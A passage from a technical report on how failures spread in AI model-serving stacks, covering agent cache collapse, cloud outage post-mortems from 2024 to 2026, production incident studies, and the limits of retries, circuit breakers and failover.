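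Coalescing is also harder to set up. Every attempt at a call must carry the same identifier and reach the proxy that holds the original call, so a gateway running on several machines needs shared records. OpenAI's standard Python client sends a retry count but no shared identifier unless the developer adds one. Retry budgets are simpler. In tests on ordinary cloud applications, *RetryGuard* (2025) found that they reduce retries but still allow futile ones for as long as an overload lasts.

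### How agents lose their cache

Lu, Zhou and colleagues found the second kind of overload in another November 2026 study, *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*. They used SGLang, an engine that can run prefill and decode on separate GPUs, with one H100 for each. They replayed 216 recorded sessions of agents working through Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The median prompt had 25,600 tokens, and 98% of all prompt tokens were repeated from the preceding call. New sessions arrived at 3.3 a minute, which used only a twelfth of the engine's prefill capacity.

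The arrival rate was then doubled for ten minutes. The engine kept getting worse even after the rate returned to 3.3 a minute. The share of prompt tokens that came from the cache fell from 0.95 to 0.27, and the median wait for the first token rose from 0.2 seconds to about 60. Sessions that arrived in the following hour had a goodput of 17 an hour, against 138 in a run without the surge. Goodput here counts sessions that finish in at most four times their ideal duration and receive their tokens at a steady pace. The engine still completed 80% as many calls as in the run without the surge, so a dashboard of completed calls would have shown a much milder problem. After a surge of only 33%, the engine recovered within twenty minutes.

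The cause is a loop between the number of active sessions and the cache:

1. A surge adds sessions, and their combined histories outgrow the cache.
2. The engine discards histories that agents are about to need again.
3. When those agents return, the engine has to process their whole conversations afresh, so every call slows down.
4. Slower calls keep sessions open longer. New ones continue to arrive, and the number of active sessions rises further.

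The last step follows from Little's law. The cache's hit rate declined slowly until the active sessions' histories totaled about twice the cache's size, and then dropped abruptly to around 0.3.

To check that the leftover sessions were responsible, Lu and colleagues ran a different surge, in which short sessions arrived at four times the base rate for ten minutes. By the end of the surge, about 110 sessions were active, 65 of them from the surge. When the researchers ended those 65, service returned to normal within two minutes. In a matching run, they let the surge sessions finish on their own, which took up to 25 minutes. By then too many ordinary sessions had built up, and their number kept growing after the last surge session ended. This is good evidence for the loop, because the two runs had the same ordinary arrivals and differed only in whether the researchers ended the surge sessions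 early.

*Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (Huang and Liu, 2026), an independent study, found the same failure on different hardware. (Wen Huang is not the Huang of the 2022 incident study.) The study ran 12 pairs of 90-minute tests on vLLM, using one AMD GPU for each run. Both runs in a pair received the same sessions at the same times, but one also received five minutes of extra arrivals. In nine pairs, only the run with the surge collapsed for good. No pair had a collapse only in the run without the surge. With the prefix cache switched off, a surge left a backlog but no lasting collapse, because the engine was already slow and had no faster state to lose. The clients never retried, so cache loss alone can sustain the failure.

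Web services can lose a cache in a similar way. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, a web application stored database results in a cache. After the researchers wiped the most popular entries, the database became overloaded and answered too late for the application to store its results, so the cache did not refill. But one stored result for a popular item can serve many later visitors, whereas most of an agent's history is useful only to that agent. The engine has to rebuild each session's history separately and may discard it again before the next call.

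### A model of the tipping point

Lu and colleagues describe the loop with a fluid model, which treats the number of sessions as a continuous quantity, like water in a tank:

dN/dt = λ − X(N) ÷ K

Here N is the number of active sessions, λ is the rate at which new sessions arrive, K is the average number of calls in a session, and X(N) is the number of calls the engine completes per second when N sessions are active. Sessions therefore finish at a rate of X(N) ÷ K.

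This rate first rises with N, because more sessions give the engine more to do. It peaks when the cache is nearly overstretched, then falls towards a low level at which almost every call misses the cache. If λ lies between the low level and the peak, the two rates are equal at two values of N. The lower value is stable because a few extra sessions make the engine finish sessions faster, which brings N back down. The higher value is a tipping point above which sessions finish more slowly than they arrive, so N keeps growing. A surge causes lasting failure if it pushes N past this point. Raising the normal load brings the two values closer together, so a smaller surge is enough to cause lasting failure.

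The model also shows which systems are at risk. The cache fails at about N = 1.9C ÷ c, where C is its size in tokens and c is the average length of a session's history. If a fraction f of the active sessions is being served at any moment, the memory for decoding, of size D, fills at about N = D ÷ (f × c). The cache fails first when

C < D ÷ 2f, approximately.

Extra decode GPUs make D larger, and slow tools make f smaller because more agents are waiting at any time. Both changes make the cache more likely to fail first. Decode GPUs add capacity, but adding them without enlarging the cache may replace one bottleneck with a more dangerous one. Lu and colleagues compared a fuller version of the model, which includes processing speeds, with simulations of 36 deployments. The model correctly predicted all 17 cases in which the cache failed first, but also predicted this for 8 of the other 19.

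Recovering from overload takes a much deeper cut in traffic than preventing it. In one simulated system, new sessions arrived at half the rate that would permanently overload it, until a ten-minute surge quadrupled arrivals. Cutting arrivals to a fifth of that overload rate did not end the overload, but cutting them to a tenth did.

Huang and Liu measured something close to this on real hardware. Their engine could finish about 0.05 sessions a second with a working cache, but only about 0.013 when every call missed. This fits the stability formula in the previous section, which gives a safe load of 0.05 ÷ 3.8, or 0.013, when there are no retries and capacity falls by a factor of 3.8. The tests ran at 0.035 and above. After a collapse, the backlog grew when sessions arrived at 0.014 a second, stayed roughly level at 0.010 and shrank at 0.006. Even at the lowest rate, the cache did not recover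 within two hours.

### BASIN and other ways out

Lu and colleagues propose a remedy called BASIN, a controller in front of the engine with some changes to the engine itself. It does four things:

- It gives each session a fixed place in line, based on its arrival time and how long its history will probably become. A difference of 30,000 tokens counts as much as 1,000 seconds of waiting, so small sessions tend to go first, but large ones are not overtaken forever.
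- It reserves cache space for the predicted full length of each session and holds new sessions back when the space runs out.
- It stores histories in decode memory that is temporarily idle.
- It refuses some sessions if arrivals exceed what the engine can finish in the long run.

On four H200 GPUs, a simpler prototype that ordered sessions only by arrival achieved 1.2 to 1.7 times the goodput of Continuum, the strongest existing system in the comparison. Continuum keeps agents' histories while their tools run. The prototype also achieved 2.35 to 3.59 times the goodput of HiCache, which only extends the cache into the host computer's memory. In the default surge test, BASIN cleared its backlog by minute 75, while Continuum took almost the full two hours. On two H100s, the prototype helped little when a surge exhausted the decode GPU first, achieving 56.7 sessions an hour against 55.3.

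The full version, with predicted lengths, ran only in simulation, where it achieved 1.2 to 2.05 times the goodput of the best alternative in each of six scenarios. These figures deserve some caution because the researchers adapted several rival systems to their own set-up, and because the simulator overestimated one rival's goodput by a factor of 2.6 in tests outside the calibration data. Its estimates for BASIN and Continuum were much more accurate.

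BASIN lets every session it admits run to the end, so it is better at preventing a collapse than at ending one quickly. When the researchers switched it on in a simulated engine that had already collapsed, the backlog took another 103 to 128 minutes to clear. Huang and Liu instead paused some active sessions between calls until the rest fitted in the cache. This restored the cache within six minutes in all seven collapsed runs, while limiting only new sessions worked once. However, the pauses cause delays. Sessions that arrived in the 20 minutes after the controls came on took a median of 11.6 minutes to finish, compared with 3.8 minutes on a server that had never collapsed.

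### Would losing a rate limiter cause this?

Zhang and Wang, like Lu and colleagues, created surges directly instead of removing a rate limiter, so we can only infer that a missing limiter would let in a surge with the same effect. Both studies used synthetic or replayed traffic on one to four GPUs, without the extra servers that a large provider could add. Zhang and Wang tested only one pattern of retries. If a client waited ten minutes for a response before retrying, the backlog would have to reach about ten minutes to start the same loop.

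The surges were also large compared with real traffic. In two records from Alibaba's model service, which Lu and colleagues scaled down to a single deployment, the busiest ten minutes were only 16–49% above the hourly average. In their simulations, surges of 25–50% caused lasting failure only in systems already close to their limit. Ordinary fluctuations are therefore less worrying for a lightly loaded service, but a limiter is there to stop the rarer, larger surges. Systems can also collapse without a surge, as two of Huang and Liu's twelve runs without extra arrivals did at about 70% of capacity.

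The closest evidence on what happens without a limit comes from Meta. In *Cap-and-Track*, Novotny, Szeto and colleagues (2026) sent one GPU about twice the load it could handle, with and without a cap on the number of calls the server would accept at once. Without the cap, the GPU stayed just as busy but goodput fell to zero. With it, goodput held steady while the excess calls waited in a separate queue. Similarly, on uncapped servers in production, the time within which 99% of calls finished rose from 5 seconds to 511. After engineers set caps and the servers began refusing calls, there were no timeouts for six days. The overload in the GPU experiment was constant, so the experiment does not show whether an uncapped server would recover after a short surge. Zhang and Wang's runs with and without a cap in the engine come closer to answering that because they used a brief surge, after which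 only the capped engine recovered reliably.

For agents, a limiter that counts calls per second may not help even when it works. Each agent waits for one answer before it sends the next call, so a slow engine receives fewer calls. In Huang and Liu's collapsed runs, the engine handled about 0.4 calls a second while more than 100 sessions were open. That was roughly half the healthy rate, and too low to trigger a limiter set to stop high call rates. A cap on active sessions prevented lasting collapse in all ten runs that used one, but the right cap depends on how long the sessions are. When the traffic changed from short sessions to long ones, the engine collapsed under caps of 22 and 34. Caps of 10 and 14 kept it working, but they had made some of the earlier, short sessions wait for minutes. A limit on the total tokens in active sessions avoided both problems.

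## What have past cloud outages shown about the loss of an intermediate service?

The experiments with retries and agents used a few GPUs and artificial surges. The best public evidence on whole systems comes from post-mortems, the accounts that operators publish after outages. Six post-mortems from December 2024 to December 2025 describe the loss of a service that other services needed to find, check or configure something. In one of these outages, customers lost an AI gateway.

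### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google Cloud's Service Control checks that each request to Google's programming interfaces comes from a caller who has permission and is within quota. It does the job of the assistant's rate limiter and part of the gateway's. On 12 June 2025 it crashed in regions worldwide at once. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, whose online checkout had trouble that day, reproduces Google's full incident report.

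On 29 May, Google added an extra quota check to Service Control and released it one region at a time, which is meant to reveal bugs before they spread. But the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release, so the code went untested. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database that Service Control reads, and the database copied it worldwide within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

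Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes they had switched off the faulty code everywhere with a "red button" its developers had built in. Smaller regions recovered first. In some of the larger ones, many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they depended on, because there was no randomised backoff to spread out the restarts. Engineers slowed the restarts and sent some of the load to other databases. In the Iowa region, full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

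Google's status page went down in the same outage, so Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google's cloud.

The crash had the same effect as failing closed, although nobody had decided that a broken quota check should stop all traffic. Google has promised to rebuild Service Control so that it fails open. Failing open would have kept many customers online in June, but there would have been no quotas to stop a surge during the outage.

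### How the failure reached an AI gateway

Seven minutes after the bad policy entered Google's database, devices began to have trouble registering with Cloudflare. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, trace this to Workers KV, a store of settings, login data and other small items that many Cloudflare products read. Workers KV runs separately in each of Cloudflare's locations and was supposed to have no single point of failure. But each location fetches whatever it has not cached from a central store, and part of that store ran on another company's cloud. Cloudflare does not name that company, but ThousandEyes, Cisco's network-monitoring business, describes the outage as a ripple effect of Google's. Cloudflare had removed one storage provider while rebuilding the store, which left a gap in its backup arrangements.

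For about two and a half hours, some 90% of requests to Workers KV failed. Three of the products that relied on it do the same jobs as parts of the shop's assistant:

| Cloudflare product | Part of the assistant | What it needed from Workers KV | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Gateway | Gateway | Settings | Errors peaked at 97% of requests |
| Workers AI | Model | Settings and routing | Every request failed |
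| Queues | Queue | The location of each queue's messages | No messages in or out |

A shop that bought all three of these parts from Cloudflare would have lost half of its six because of a blank field at a company it might have no contract with. Its gateway would have been down and unable to switch to another model provider, so the engineers would have needed a way to call a model without the gateway.

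Cloudflare's products handled the missing store differently. Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications, fails closed by design, so every identity-based login failed. For Turnstile, which checks that a website's visitors are human, Cloudflare used kill switches to skip the failing step. This let visitors through, but someone could have reused a valid pass several times.

The outage also affected traffic that did not need Workers KV. Devices that had lost their connection kept trying to register again, and the extra load slowed or broke some ordinary website requests in São Paulo, Philadelphia, Atlanta and Raleigh. At 19:32 UTC, engineers made two products discard their requests to the store to reduce its load. The store began to recover at 20:23. Products refilling their caches then ran into rate limits, but service was back to normal by 20:28. Discarding requests may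 have helped the store recover, but the post-mortem includes no comparison to confirm this.

### AWS, October 2025

AWS had a much slower recovery four months later. The fault began in DNS, the internet's address system, which programs use to find DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. One component draws up plans that list which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three others, called Enactors, work independently to put the latest plan into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how two of them interfered with each other in Northern Virginia on the night of 19 October:

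1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was by now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, and all the addresses for DynamoDB's regional endpoint disappeared with it.

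The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. AWS ran three Enactors for resilience, but the fault could occur only because more than one was running. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs could not open new connections to the database in that region. Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

The disruption lasted almost twelve more hours. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, has a manager that holds a lease on each physical server and checks in with it every few minutes. These checks need DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring all night. When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew so many leases that the renewals timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

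AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure, because the manager still could not make progress after the trigger ended at 2:25. Engineers had no written procedure for it. At 4:14 they limited incoming work and restarted some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again.

The backlog then moved to the service that distributes network settings to new machines, which did not catch up until 10:36. As a result, some new machines started without a working network. Load balancers regularly test machines and stop sending traffic to those that fail. These tests now failed even for some healthy machines, so capacity kept leaving service and coming back, which also overloaded the testing system. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped.

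AWS Lambda, one of the affected services, resembles the assistant's queue and worker agents in that it runs customers' code when a message arrives in a queue. The component that collects these messages failed during the DNS fault and did not recover when the database did. Engineers restored it at 4:40 and cleared the backlog by 6:00. If the same thing happened at the shop, customers would keep receiving replies about their refunds while the refund tasks went unprocessed.

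AWS's support site had a fallback that covered only one kind of failure. The site was designed to keep working without its account-data subsystem if requests to that subsystem failed. That night the subsystem responded, but with invalid data, so the site did not bypass it and locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 is close to a natural experiment, because the same oversized file made two versions of the company's proxy fail in different ways. The newer version returned errors, while the older one gave every visitor a bot score of zero.

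Prince traces the file to a change that engineers made to a database's permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that builds the file requested a table's columns without specifying the database, so under the new permissions it also returned the columns of a second, underlying database. Engineers were introducing the change gradually, and the query ran every five minutes. At first, each new file could be good or bad depending on which machine handled the query, so the network failed, recovered and failed again.

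This looked like an attack, and the suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down too. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors reached customers. The team was not confident that the file was responsible until 13:37, and did not have a good one in place everywhere until 14:30.

The older proxy, which failed silently, did less damage than the newer one while the fault lasted. At 13:05, before they were confident of the cause, engineers moved Workers KV and Access to the older proxy, and errors fell even though it had the same fault. However, customers had not been assigned to the two versions at random, and Cloudflare does not report how many were on each. The newer proxy's error codes also exposed the silent failure. If the whole network had run the older proxy, engineers would have had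 to work out the fault from complaints about blocked visitors.

The harm from the silent failure also depended on what a score of zero meant. At Cloudflare, it marked a visitor as a bot, which gave people who were turned away a reason to complain. If the assistant's input filter got stuck on a risk score of zero, the gateway would treat every message as safe. Messages that break policy would reach the model, and no customer would have a reason to report it.

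Some companies got around the outage by bypassing Cloudflare. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) tracked them from outside. From 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem, a growing number changed their DNS records so that visitors reached their servers directly. Their sites became reachable but lost Cloudflare's bot filtering and nearby caches. Network delay between a test machine in Tokyo and the social network X rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. Some companies did not return to Cloudflare for a day or more.

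Other customers could not change their settings at all. The login page of Cloudflare's dashboard uses Turnstile, which had failed. Cloudflare later acknowledged that this shut out anyone who was not already logged in and had no access token. Once the good file was in place, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the dashboard for another 50 minutes.

A second outage followed on 5 December. Cloudflare (2025) was rolling out protection against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular web framework, and an internal testing tool could not handle the change. Engineers turned the tool off through a system that updates every server within seconds. They used a kill switch that nobody had applied to that type of rule before, and the older proxy's code then looked for a result that no longer existed. The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected sites behind 28% of Cloudflare's web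 traffic. This time the older proxy returned errors and the newer one worked, so the milder failure in November is weak evidence of which version is more robust in general.

### OpenAI, December 2024

Monitoring a system can also slow it or bring it down. In November, Cloudflare's debugging tools used so much processor time recording the crashes that they slowed responses. At OpenAI a year earlier, monitoring software caused the whole outage.

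On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a new service to collect measurements from Kubernetes, the software that manages its clusters (groups of servers). Each cluster has a control plane, which administers it, and a data plane, which does the actual work, such as running models. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the new service made every server send the control plane requests that took a lot of computing resources to handle, and each request took more in a larger cluster. A test on a smaller cluster had shown no problem. In most of the large clusters, thousands of servers sent these requests at once and the control plane failed.

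The models could have kept running without the control plane, but OpenAI's services used it to look up each other's addresses. Each server kept a cache of recent addresses, which worked for about 20 minutes. This failure mode is called failing stale. The caches delayed the damage but also hid it, and the installation continued across the remaining clusters. When the cached addresses expired, all the servers requested new ones, which put still more load on the control plane.

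Alerts went off at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16, just as customers began to notice. They needed the control plane to remove the new service, but it was too busy to respond. They tried shrinking the clusters, blocking some requests and adding control-plane servers at the same time. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38. Recovery stalled again in some clusters because many services were downloading what they needed to start up all at once.

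A fail-stale default therefore needs its own alarm. If the shop's gateway falls back on old filter rules, it should alert engineers immediately so they can respond before those rules stop being good enough.

### What internal incident records add

Post-mortems describe only a few large outages. Two studies from inside Microsoft cover many more incidents, most of which the public never heard about.

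Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, collected hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. For causes and symptoms, they read a much smaller set of severe incidents with detailed explanations. Microsoft did not let them publish the size of this set, so the shares below come without counts:

| Cause of severe incidents | Share |
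|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as faulty hardware, networks and storage | 27.2% |
| Configuration | 24.5% |
| Bugs in code | 21.5% |
| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1% |
| Operators' errors, such as expired credentials | 12.7% |

No category corresponds to the loss of an intermediate service, but some of the details are relevant. Bugs that engineers could fix only by changing several services caused 6.3% of the severe incidents, and code that mishandled errors caused another 6.3%. In one example of mishandled errors, the software ignored a failed deployment and let an invalid model keep answering requests.

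Silent failures, in which the service returned bad results without an error, made up 14.5% of severe incidents. They include content filter malfunctions (3.8% of all severe incidents), in which the filter let harmful text through or blocked legitimate requests. Automated monitoring often missed bad results, and users reported them instead. Across the larger collection, people rather than monitors detected 38.3% of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. The AI incidents also took about 1.7 times as long to resolve on average. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so part of this gap may reflect how new they were.

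Ranganathan and colleagues examined 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025. Failures of inference engines dominated the sample. They attribute about 20% of the incidents to infrastructure, 16% to model configuration and 4% to operations such as faulty alerts. Their breakdown suggests that about seven of the 156 came from helper programs that run beside each service, the software that routes traffic between services, or a shared data store. About 20 more came from missing or incorrect headers, the labels that travel with a request from one component to the next. The researchers assigned each incident to one cause, usually the first that its summary mentioned, so these counts of intermediate failures probably miss cases where middleware made another fault worse.

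Around 96% of the incidents affected a single endpoint, the address at which one deployed model receives requests. The sample contains only incidents of grades 2 and 2.5 on Microsoft's severity scale, which runs from 0, the worst, to 4. A failure that spread across many services, like those in the post-mortems where one fault took down dozens of products, would probably have a worse grade and fall outside the sample. The study is therefore good evidence that most serious incidents stay contained, but weak evidence about the few that spread. Contained incidents can still last a long time, and in May 2025 a quarter of them took more than about 49 hours to bring under control.

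### What the outages have in common

In three of the six outages, software trusted data or settings from its own operator. Google's quota check could not handle blank fields, Cloudflare's proxies could not handle a file with over 200 entries, and the older proxy could not handle a rule without a result. Engineers usually check data from customers more carefully than data from colleagues. After the November outage, Prince promised that Cloudflare would check its own configuration files as strictly as users' input. The shop's gateway reads similar internal data, such as a list of models, a table of limits and the filter's settings.

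In the same three outages, the change reached the whole network almost at once. Google and Cloudflare both released new code in stages but sent out data and settings in seconds. Cloudflare considers this the main similarity between its two outages. In December 2025 it was working to extend staged releases to configuration and reviewing how each product should fail. But a staged release can catch a fault only if something triggers the fault during the release and each stage lasts long enough for the effects to appear. Google's release went through every region without the faulty code running, and OpenAI finished its installation in 29 minutes while caches hid the effects for 20.

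The most common feature was a crowded recovery, which occurred in five of the six. Where the post-mortems give both times, they show how far recovery could outlast the repair:

| Outage | Time to fix the original fault | Time to full recovery | What crowded the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2025 | 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | Restarting copies of Service Control |
| AWS, October 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes | Server leases, then network settings |
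| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 3 hours | About 5½ hours | Login attempts |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 25 minutes | 25 minutes | Nothing reported |

The December outage may have avoided this problem because it was short and engineers could reverse the change. The AWS figures are the most worrying because the original fault accounted for less than a fifth of the disruption. AWS now plans to limit incoming work to the overloaded network service based on the length of that service's queue. Unlike the assistant's fixed limiter, that limiter would respond to a backlog.

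Operators can also slow a recovery on purpose. In October 2026, a power failure shut down one of the three zones in a British region of Google's cloud. Google Cloud (2026) reports that engineers checked the storage systems first and then let traffic back in gradually. Even so, about 45% of the installations of Looker, Google's data-analysis product, stopped responding because their messaging layer, an intermediate service, could not reconnect to its database. Engineers restarted that layer by hand, which reduced the figure to about 15% within two hours, but problems in the underlying container service then raised it to 35%.

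These patterns all come from outages that operators chose or had promised to explain. AWS commits to a public summary only when an event has broad and significant effects on customers. Failures contained by a sensible default are therefore mostly missing, so the post-mortems can't show how often such defaults work. Operators also write these accounts themselves and rarely say how many customers each part of a failure affected. Silent failures are probably the most under-represented, because someone has to notice a fault before explaining it. The invalid account data at AWS and the zero scores at Cloudflare became public only as details of much more visible outages.

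## Do retries, failover and circuit breakers stop a failure from spreading?

Retries, failover and circuit breakers work well against faults that are brief, visible and confined to one service. But they mostly postpone or redirect calls, so the work still has to be done. A retry repeats the call later, a circuit breaker often sends it to a fallback, and failover sends it to another provider. If the receiving service has no spare capacity when the call arrives, the failure spreads.

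### Backoff with a random delay

A client whose call has failed can wait before it tries again. With exponential backoff, the longest possible wait doubles after each failure until it reaches a cap. With jitter, the client picks a random moment within that wait. In a common version, the delay before retry number k is

a random time between 0 and min(M, b × 2ᵏ⁻¹)

where b is the longest first wait and M is the cap. If b is 1 second and M is 30 seconds, the client waits up to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, and after that up to 30 seconds each time.

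Pandey and Singh ran 100 agents in parallel against a simulated provider, with no random part in the retry wait. The provider returned errors only briefly, but every agent retried after the same fixed interval, so the 100 calls arrived together, exceeded the rate limit, failed and were retried together. A quarter of the requests never succeeded. Such waves of retries also cost money if the provider charges for answers that are cut off partway. With the randomized doubling waits described above, the agents' fifth retries would be spread over about 16 seconds, or roughly six a second.

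Backoff works only if clients keep retrying for long enough. In Pandey and Singh's published script, 100 agents call a provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. However the agents space their calls, the last calls can't get through for about six minutes. A client that retries three times, with waits of up to 1, 2 and 4 seconds, gives up within seven seconds. If the waits kept doubling without a cap, a client would need about ten retries to keep trying for six minutes.

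Backoff doesn't reduce the load in an outage that outlasts the delays. With four attempts per request, the assistant's load climbs to 80 calls a second, the same as without backoff. Reducing it requires limiting the retries themselves, for example with the retry budgets in Zhang and Wang's experiments.

### A slow store and a hundred gateways

A circuit breaker is code that stops calling a failing service for a while and then tests it with a few requests. Its names come from electrical circuits, where current flows only when the circuit is closed. It has three states:

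1. **Closed.** Calls go through as normal, and the breaker counts failures.
2. **Open.** After a set number of failures, every call fails at once without contacting the service, and the caller uses its fallback if it has one.
3. **Half-open.** After a set time, the breaker lets a test call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again.

LiteLLM added a circuit breaker to its gateway to protect it from failures in Redis, a fast data store that the gateway queries on nearly every request to check limits, look up cached data and track spending. Redis adds a few milliseconds when working normally. *Making the AI Gateway Resilient to Redis Failures* (Jaffer, 2026) explains why a slow Redis is worse than one that is down. This is the vendor's own account, written by LiteLLM's chief technology officer, and it includes no measurements.

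If Redis is down, each call to it fails immediately, and the gateway gets the same information from its main database. A slow Redis still accepts connections, but each operation hangs for 20 to 30 seconds before it times out. In Jaffer's example, 100 copies of the gateway each wait 30 seconds on every permission check, so their threads fill up and requests queue behind them. When the waits expire, all 100 copies query the main database. It receives 100 times its normal load and fails too, and by then the whole gateway is down.

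LiteLLM's breaker opens after five consecutive failures. The gateway then skips Redis and goes straight to the database. After 60 seconds, the breaker tests Redis again. The breaker has been on by default since version 1.82.0.

The breaker shortens the wait, but only after the first calls have timed out. If the assistant's gateway used a store that hung for 30 seconds, the first five failures would arrive about 30 seconds after the trouble began. By then some 600 requests would be waiting, and opening the breaker would not release them. A breaker therefore works best with a short timeout. If the timeout were one second, only about 20 requests would be waiting.

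The breaker's effect on the database is less clear. Jaffer writes that it keeps the database's load "bounded", but gives no figure for the bound. The breaker prevents a pile-up of waiting requests, and probably many retries from impatient callers, but while it is open, every check that Redis would have answered still goes to the database. If Redis normally answers 99% of lookups, losing it multiplies the database's load by 100 with or without a breaker. The database must be able to handle that load, so an operator should measure it before relying on the fallback.

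Jaffer's printed code also differs from the accompanying description, in which one request tests whether Redis has recovered. In the code, the first request after 60 seconds puts the breaker in the half-open state, and every later request also passes until the first one returns. If the first request hangs for 30 seconds before failing, so do all the requests that arrive in the meantime. Each of their failures restarts the 60-second clock, so the full cycle takes two minutes. As long as Redis stayed this slow, about a quarter of requests in steady traffic would still wait 30 seconds. The version that LiteLLM ships may handle this differently, but anyone who copies the printed code should add a check that admits only one test request.

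### Failover and spare capacity

Failover to a second model provider takes several steps:

1. The gateway gets an error from the first provider, or a timeout expires, or a breaker is already open.
2. It converts the request to the second provider's format and attaches that provider's key and the conversation so far.
3. It sends the request and returns the answer to the customer.
4. It tests the first provider from time to time and moves traffic back once the tests succeed.

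The second provider needs enough spare capacity for the extra calls. Suppose the shop grows until its assistant makes 50 calls a second, which the gateway splits evenly between two providers. Each can serve 40 calls a second and receives 25, which leaves room for 15 more. If one fails, the other receives all 50, 10 more than it can serve.

If the gateway refuses those 10, four in five customers still get an answer. If it refuses none, the queue at the second provider grows, and within two minutes waits exceed the callers' 30-second deadline. Retries can then keep the second provider overloaded. With failover and no limit, the shop can lose nearly all its calls, rather than the half it would have lost without failover.

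For n providers that each have capacity C and each carry a load x, the total load is nx. When one fails, the others have to carry nx ÷ (n − 1) each, and this must not exceed C. Therefore

x ≤ C × (n − 1) ÷ n

For a system with n equal providers to survive the failure of one, each provider has to keep 1/n of its capacity free, so the spare capacity always adds up to one whole provider. If there are two providers and each can handle 40 calls a second, each can safely carry only 20. To survive k failures at once, each provider has to keep k/n of its capacity free.

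More providers make the reserve cheaper. For a total of 50 calls a second:

| Providers | Capacity needed at each | Total capacity | Share in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 67% |
| 4 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 75% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 80% |

These figures are minimums because they leave out the calls that were waiting when the first provider failed. Suppose that provider hangs and the gateway's timeout is 30 seconds. When the first timeouts expire, the breaker opens and new calls go straight to the second provider. The 750 calls already waiting follow at 25 a second as they time out. For 30 seconds the second provider therefore receives 75 calls a second: its usual 25, 25 new calls redirected from the first provider and 25 that have timed out. If it can serve exactly 50 a second, a queue of 750 calls forms and never clears, and every later customer waits 15 seconds.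 A 5-second timeout would reduce that wait to 2.5 seconds.

Agent calls need even more spare capacity, because the second provider has none of the agents' cached histories and must process each conversation from the beginning. A provider that can handle 25 more ordinary calls a second may not be able to handle 25 more agent calls.

The shop also doesn't own the capacity it relies on. Its share of a provider is usually a rate limit on an account. When a large provider fails, its other customers may switch to the same rivals at the same time, so a rival may be unable to deliver the shop's full contracted limit that day.

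On 19 July 2026, maintenance at a cloud provider removed one copy of a database behind an internal OpenAI identity service. OpenAI (2026) reports that the remaining copies in the region could not handle the full workload. Requests slowed or failed, caches became less effective, and the load on dependent services rose. Automatic failover did not move enough traffic to other regions, so protective controls began to refuse requests. Recovery began when engineers redirected traffic by hand, 38 minutes after the trouble started. OpenAI now plans to check explicitly that its services can survive the loss of one database copy, and to strengthen its retry and circuit-breaker controls.

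Redirecting traffic can cause an overload too. Five days earlier, a routing change sent a small part of the available capacity much more of ChatGPT's web traffic than intended. OpenAI reversed the change after about 40 minutes of errors and is adding limits on how much traffic a staged change can move at once.

Automatic protection can prolong an outage as well. On 23 July, faulty network maintenance at an infrastructure provider cut off traffic to one region, and engineers moved traffic elsewhere. Service had begun to recover when the provider's automatic defence against denial-of-service attacks started dropping traffic in more regions. This second disruption lasted until the afternoon. OpenAI does not explain what triggered the defence. One guess is that the abrupt shift of traffic between regions resembled an attack.

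### When the protection is the faulty part

Retry rules, limiters and failover code are needed most when a provider is failing, so their bugs tend to appear then. *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh's catalogue from July 2026, sorts gateway faults by the layer where they begin and by whether they are loud (ordinary monitoring detects them) or silent. The layers are network, streaming, session state, model behaviour, and governance and cost, which covers limits, budgets and retries.

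| Fault | Layer | Detectability | Fix that the catalogue recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blocking call freezes the gateway process | Network | Loud | Short timeouts, or a separate thread for the call |
| The gateway merges two tool calls | Streaming | Silent | Keep the provider's own labels |
| Conversations mix under load | Session state | Silent | A separate copy of each history |
| A limit counter stays up after provider errors | Governance and cost | Loud | Counters that expire |
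| Agents retry in step | Governance and cost | Loud | Backoff with jitter, and a circuit breaker |

Provider errors trigger both governance faults. One is the stuck LiteLLM counter described earlier, and one user reported that the refusals stopped only when someone cleared the counter by hand. Waiting does not help. Failover does not help either, because the limit applies to the customer's key, whichever provider the gateway chooses.

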